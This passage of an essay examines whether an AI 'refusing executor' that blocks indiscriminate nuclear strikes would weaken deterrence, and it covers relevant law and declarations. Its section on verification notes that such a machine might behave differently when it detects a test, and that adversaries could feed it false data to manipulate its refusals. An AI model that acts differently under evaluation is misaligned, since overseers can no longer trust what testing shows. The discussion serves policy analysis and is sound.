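Amodei also wrote, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, that fully autonomous weapons cannot yet be relied on for the "critical judgment" that trained troops show every day. Part of that judgment is knowing when to refuse, so his argument supports adding a machine to a human crew but counts against replacing the crew with one.

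The courts disagreed about whether the government could treat a supplier with such limits as a threat. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally, finding that officials had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model" (Huamani, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September, in a separate case, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

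The government also had other suppliers. Huamani reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first measures against Anthropic. If a government accepts a refusing executor only because its supplier insists, and looks for a more obedient one, it may still intend the attacks the machine refuses. It would give much better evidence of having given up that intention if it asked for a machine that refuses them, made the refusal hard to remove and took cities off its target lists.

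## Checking whether a force that refuses would still prevent war

A government that gives up the power to destroy cities may tempt an enemy to attack it. This matters morally as well as militarily, because John Paul II and the American bishops accepted deterrence for a time only in the hope that it would prevent nuclear war. In paragraph 175 of *The Challenge of Peace*, the National Conference of Catholic Bishops described the moral duty of the time as preventing nuclear war "from ever occurring" while protecting justice, freedom and independence. A force built to refuse indiscriminate attacks would fail that test if it made nuclear war more likely, even if its owners' intentions were innocent.

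Such a failure would not entitle the government to threaten cities again. The bishops ruled out intending to kill the innocent even to deter a nuclear war, so a government that accepted their rule would have to look for other protection, perhaps stronger conventional forces.

### When a threat deters

Kenny describes deterrence as an attempt to add something to an adversary's practical reasoning. In the simplest version of that reasoning, the adversary does not attack if:

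believed chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation > expected gain from attacking

A threat is lawful here if it covers only attacks that are both discriminate and proportionate. The table compares a lawful threat with a threat to cities, using invented numbers, including for the attacker's losses.

| Threat | Believed chance | Cost | Expected cost | Deters a gain of 50? | Deters a gain of 150? |
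|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 20% | 1,000 | 200 | Yes | Yes |
| Lawful | 80% | 150 | 120 | Yes | No |
| Cities, believed less | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | Yes | No |

The city threat deters more in the first case because the enormous loss it threatens makes up for the enemy's doubts. If the enemy thinks there is less than a 12 per cent chance that the city threat would be carried out, the lawful threat deters more. But even an enemy who was certain of lawful retaliation would expect to lose only 150, so making the lawful threat more believable could never deter an attack worth more than that to the enemy.

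An enemy has good reason to doubt a threat to attack cities. Kenny quoted a pamphlet in which the British government defended deterrence by saying that a nuclear attack would be "madness" for either side. If a government threatens to do something it considers mad, its enemy must conclude that it is either mad or lying. Kenny allowed that the government may have meant only that striking first would be mad, but he thought that retaliating would be irrational too, since it would come too late to protect anyone.

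A lawful strike could destroy missiles that the enemy has not yet fired, so it is easier to believe that leaders would order one. But 80 per cent may still be too high, because the defender's leaders might hold back for fear that the enemy would use its remaining missiles to destroy their cities. If the enemy put the chance of a lawful reply at only 30 per cent, its expected cost would be 45, too little to deter even an attack that would gain it 50.

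### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that a government loses nothing by not attacking. In a crisis, though, it may think that it is about to be attacked itself. Suppose it would gain 50 by attacking and expects to lose 120 to retaliation, a net loss of 70. If it also sees a 30 per cent chance that waiting will let the other side strike first, and would lose 300 in that strike, then waiting has an expected loss of 90. It now has a reason to attack, although it would gain no more than before and believes the threat of retaliation just as firmly.

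Some wars might also start without any such calculation. In 1979 an operator's mistake at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado sent out a false warning of nuclear attack, and fighters took off from three bases before anyone found the error. A threat cannot deter an attack that isn't happening, although a command system that is slower and less easily triggered may keep a country from retaliating after a false alarm.

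It is also hard to know what an enemy government fears losing. Some rulers may care much more about the army that keeps them in power than about their people. McGray thought that threats to military bases and industry deterred Soviet leaders more than threats to cities did, though he gave no examples. If he was right, the figure of 150 in the table is too low.

The formula also leaves out what happens if deterrence fails. Suppose that an attack would kill 10 million of the defender's people, and that retaliation against cities would kill another 50 million, while a lawful reply would kill 10,000. If the threat to retaliate against cities failed 1 per cent of the time, the expected deaths would be 600,000. A refusing force could fail 5 per cent of the time and still lead to fewer expected deaths, about 500,000. But the expected deaths among the defender's own people would rise from 100,000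 to 500,000, and few governments would agree to that. The bishops could hardly welcome it either, since they wanted to prevent nuclear war and not only to make it less deadly.

Nobody can replace these invented numbers with measured ones. The bishops noted in paragraph 169 that the absence of nuclear war since 1945 does not prove that deterrence prevented it. Similarly, Kenny quotes McGeorge Bundy, a former American national security adviser, as saying that the Soviet Union had not used force against NATO, but that it was only an assumption that nuclear weapons were needed to prevent it from doing so.

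### If the enemy knows that its cities are safe

Krauthammer and O'Brien argued against the bishops that weapons do not deter without the will to use them. McGray also quotes the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who wrote that the principle of "Use, Never" and the principle of deterrence "mutually annihilate each other".

These critics were attacking a promise never to use nuclear weapons at all. A force that refuses only indiscriminate attacks could still destroy an invading army or a remote airfield, so the objection applies to it only if nothing less than the loss of cities would deter a nuclear-armed enemy. That is plausible for an enemy with a great deal to gain, as the table shows. The objection is also stronger once a war has begun, because an enemy whose own cities are safe has less reason to spare the defender's.

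One reply relies on sufficiency, the rule that a state needs only enough force to deter nuclear use. A government that isn't trying to deter conventional invasions or win diplomatic contests can manage with a weaker threat, because a nuclear attack usually offers the attacker little. Kenny pointed out that even the wickedest enemy is unlikely to launch one for no reason, and that victory is worth little if it leaves the victor with a devastated country.

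Sufficiency is less helpful in deciding how many weapons a force that refuses indiscriminate attacks would need. Kenny noted that a single British Polaris submarine could do more damage than any Soviet government was likely to tolerate, but its warheads would have had to fall on cities or on military targets in densely populated areas. A government that spares those places would need to threaten many scattered military targets to cause comparable loss. The deterrent that needs the fewest weapons is therefore the one that would kill the most civilians, and a refusing force may need more weapons than the force it replaces.

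Another reply, which extends Ramsey's and Langan's point about uncertainty, is that the enemy would not fully trust the force to refuse. The enemy might suspect a secret override, a software fault or a few crewed bombers held in reserve. Bundy called this kind of deterrence "existential", because it depends on the weapons' existence and on uncertainty about what could happen, rather than on declared policy.

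The enemy needs to doubt the refusal only slightly to be deterred. Suppose it still sees an 80 per cent chance of retaliation, made up of a 5 per cent chance of an attack on cities and a 75 per cent chance of a lawful attack. Its expected loss is then 50 from the first and 112.5 from the second, or 162.5 in total, which is enough to deter an attack worth 150 to it. This reply seems right about how the enemy would reason, but it gives the government an awkward motive to leave the refusal slightly unreliable.

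### A force that looks ready to strike first

A force that refuses indiscriminate attacks might also deter too little if it seems to threaten the enemy's ability to retaliate. In paragraph 184, the bishops preferred counterforce targeting because it protects civilians, but they warned that a purely counterforce strategy may seem to pose this threat to other nations, which would make deterrence "unstable in a crisis and war more likely".

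An enemy that fears losing its missiles in a crisis may fire early, or arrange to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, which makes a false alarm like the one in 1979 much more dangerous. Kenny thought removing an adversary's nuclear threat was the most valuable prize a war could offer in the nuclear age. Destroying cities would not remove that threat, so a force that could only destroy cities would give neither side this reason to shoot first.

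The danger is greater if the force also aims at the enemy's commanders. Kenny drew on Paul Bracken's study of nuclear command to criticise American plans for early strikes on the Soviet command system. He argued that these plans encouraged the Soviet Union to plan to launch under attack, and that the strikes would leave nobody in Moscow with whom to end the war.

A remote missile field, the target of Order A, is one of the easiest nuclear targets to justify by discrimination and proportionality, but also one of the most destabilising to threaten. A refusing executor that checks each order separately would raise no objection to an arsenal built entirely for such attacks, although that arsenal might help to start the war.

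The designers could add a rule that the machine refuses every nuclear attack until an enemy has used a nuclear weapon. The rule would prevent only first use, which the bishops condemned. But an enemy who couldn't inspect the machine would still judge the force by what its missiles can do.

A force that visibly could not disarm anyone would be more reassuring. A hundred single-warhead missiles cannot destroy four hundred silos, and bombers that take hours to arrive are of little use for a surprise attack on missiles that can be launched in minutes. The government could aim such a force at armies, ports and airfields instead, but it would then have fewer lawful targets and so a weaker threat. A government therefore cannot make its force both as frightening as the moral limits allow and as stable as possible. Since the bishops wanted above all to prevent a nuclear war, they would presumably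 have accepted a weaker threat, as they did when they opposed missiles that could quickly destroy the other side's.

### Refusal by one side or by both

If only one country gives up attacks on cities, an enemy can still threaten to destroy one of its cities to make it give way in a dispute. The refusing country can answer only with threats to military targets. Kenny regarded surrender to such blackmail as the main danger of complete disarmament. The danger is smaller here because the country still has weapons to punish an attack, but it would matter if the enemy cared more about winning the dispute than about its bases.

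If both countries use refusing executors, neither can blackmail the other in this way, and a war that began with strikes on military targets would be less likely to end with cities destroyed. Mutual refusal would remove Kenny's objection that limited threats secretly depend on unlimited ones, but it would not prevent war by itself. Two countries whose forces can attack only military targets may fear each other more than two whose forces are aimed at cities, and leaders who expect to keep their cities may be more willing to take risks. Mutual refusal would therefore work best alongside an agreement to limit the weapons that can destroy missiles in their silos.

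A government can give up the intention to massacre civilians without waiting for such an agreement. It would need the agreement mainly to make the change safer for itself.

Verifying the refusal would be much harder than counting missiles, because an inspector who can see a silo still cannot tell from outside whether the computer connected to it would refuse to attack a city. He could run thousands of test orders, but the machine might behave differently when it detected a test, and engineers could replace its software after he left. Each side would also hesitate to show the other how its machine works, because an enemy who understood it might feed it false information to make it refuse lawful orders too.

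Inspectors could check physical limits more easily than they could check whether a machine would refuse an indiscriminate attack. These limits include the number of warheads, their explosive power and the time they need to reach their targets. They don't prove that a machine would refuse, and a small warhead can still kill a large part of a city, and a slow bomber can still reach one. But the limits would reduce the damage if the promise to refuse were broken, and they would also reassure an enemy who feared a first strike.

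Successful verification would weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, a 5 per cent chance that the refusal would fail raised the enemy's expected loss from an attack to 162.5. If inspectors removed that doubt and the enemy expected an 80 per cent chance of an entirely lawful reply, the expected loss would fall to 120 and would no longer deter the attack worth 150. A country has little reason to accept this alone, but two countries might accept it together if each valued the safety of its own cities more than the extra fear it could cause the other.

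### What governments have promised about human control

Governments have begun to say that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, though they have made no agreement about machines that refuse. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

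The sentence is better understood as a ban on letting machines start a nuclear attack. It does not obviously exclude a machine that can only refuse, since people would still make every decision to use a weapon. A president might object that he does not control a decision if a machine can block it, but by that reasoning a missile officer who refused to fire would also violate human control, which is absurd because the officer is human. The sentence provides no way to check what either country does.

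The two governments made little visible progress on nuclear arms when their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026), Donald Trump told reporters that they had discussed denuclearisation but that he did not want to say "anybody committed". China's foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control in his press statement.

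American law goes slightly further than the joint statement. Congress declared it national policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions about nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* identifies this as section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025. A lock added to a human crew respects the principle because people still have to turn the keys, but a machine that replaced the crew would violate it, even if it refused every order to destroy a city. Congress also named the validation of communications from commanders as a safeguard, so a lock that rejected a genuine order as false might count as compromising it.

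In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would turn part of this policy into a prohibition. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The ban would still allow a lock, because refusing to launch is not such a decision.

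Other parts of the draft might cause more trouble, because they would require autonomous systems both to comply with the law of armed conflict and to include fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control. The committee largely based its text on a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026), which would have operators keep a way to deactivate systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior". These precautions are sensible when a machine goes wrong and the people in charge behave lawfully, but a refusing executor is meant for the opposite case, in which the machine follows the law and a person gives a criminal order. If the crew could use manual control to switch off the refusal within minutes, the leaders could once again intend a massacre. Congress could avoid this by requiring only an override that stops attacks.

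The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, so planners could use one AI system to choose targets and another to check them. If both relied on the same mistaken data about where civilians live, the check would be of little use.

None of this was law by the autumn. Cooper and Burke reported in mid-October, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), that the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's had reached only the committee stage. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include such rules, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

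### The Rome declaration

In July 2026 more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, religious leaders and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met at the Vatican to discuss AI and nuclear war. Their declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), states that an automated system should never make "the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon". The participants also called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems.

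The word "final" affects how engineers might build a lock. If the missile waited for a machine's approval after the crew turned its keys, someone could argue that the machine had made the final decision. The designers could avoid this by having the machine check the order first and leaving the last action to the crew. The word "reckless" is vaguer. It suggests that some uses of AI in these systems might be acceptable, but the participants did not say which, and a treaty would have to specify them.

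The participants wanted AI developers to publish the principles that guide their models and to be liable if the models depart from them. If these rules covered a refusing executor, publication would give an adversary some evidence of what the machine is supposed to refuse, and liability would give the company a reason to make sure it does. Liability would do little after a nuclear war, but it could matter earlier, if tests showed that the machine would obey an order to destroy a city. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, quoted in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026), thought the declaration's practical value would depend on whether governments turned its principles into rules.

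Some of the declaration's older proposals would help a refusing force more than its proposals about AI. The participants asked nuclear states to lower alert levels, give leaders more time to decide and stop planning to launch on warning. A lock cannot detect a false alarm, so the force may still carry out a lawful strike in response to an attack that never happened. Leaders who can wait until a warhead has landed do not have to rely on the alarm, and a country whose forces would survive that long has much less reason to fear an enemy's counterforce missiles.
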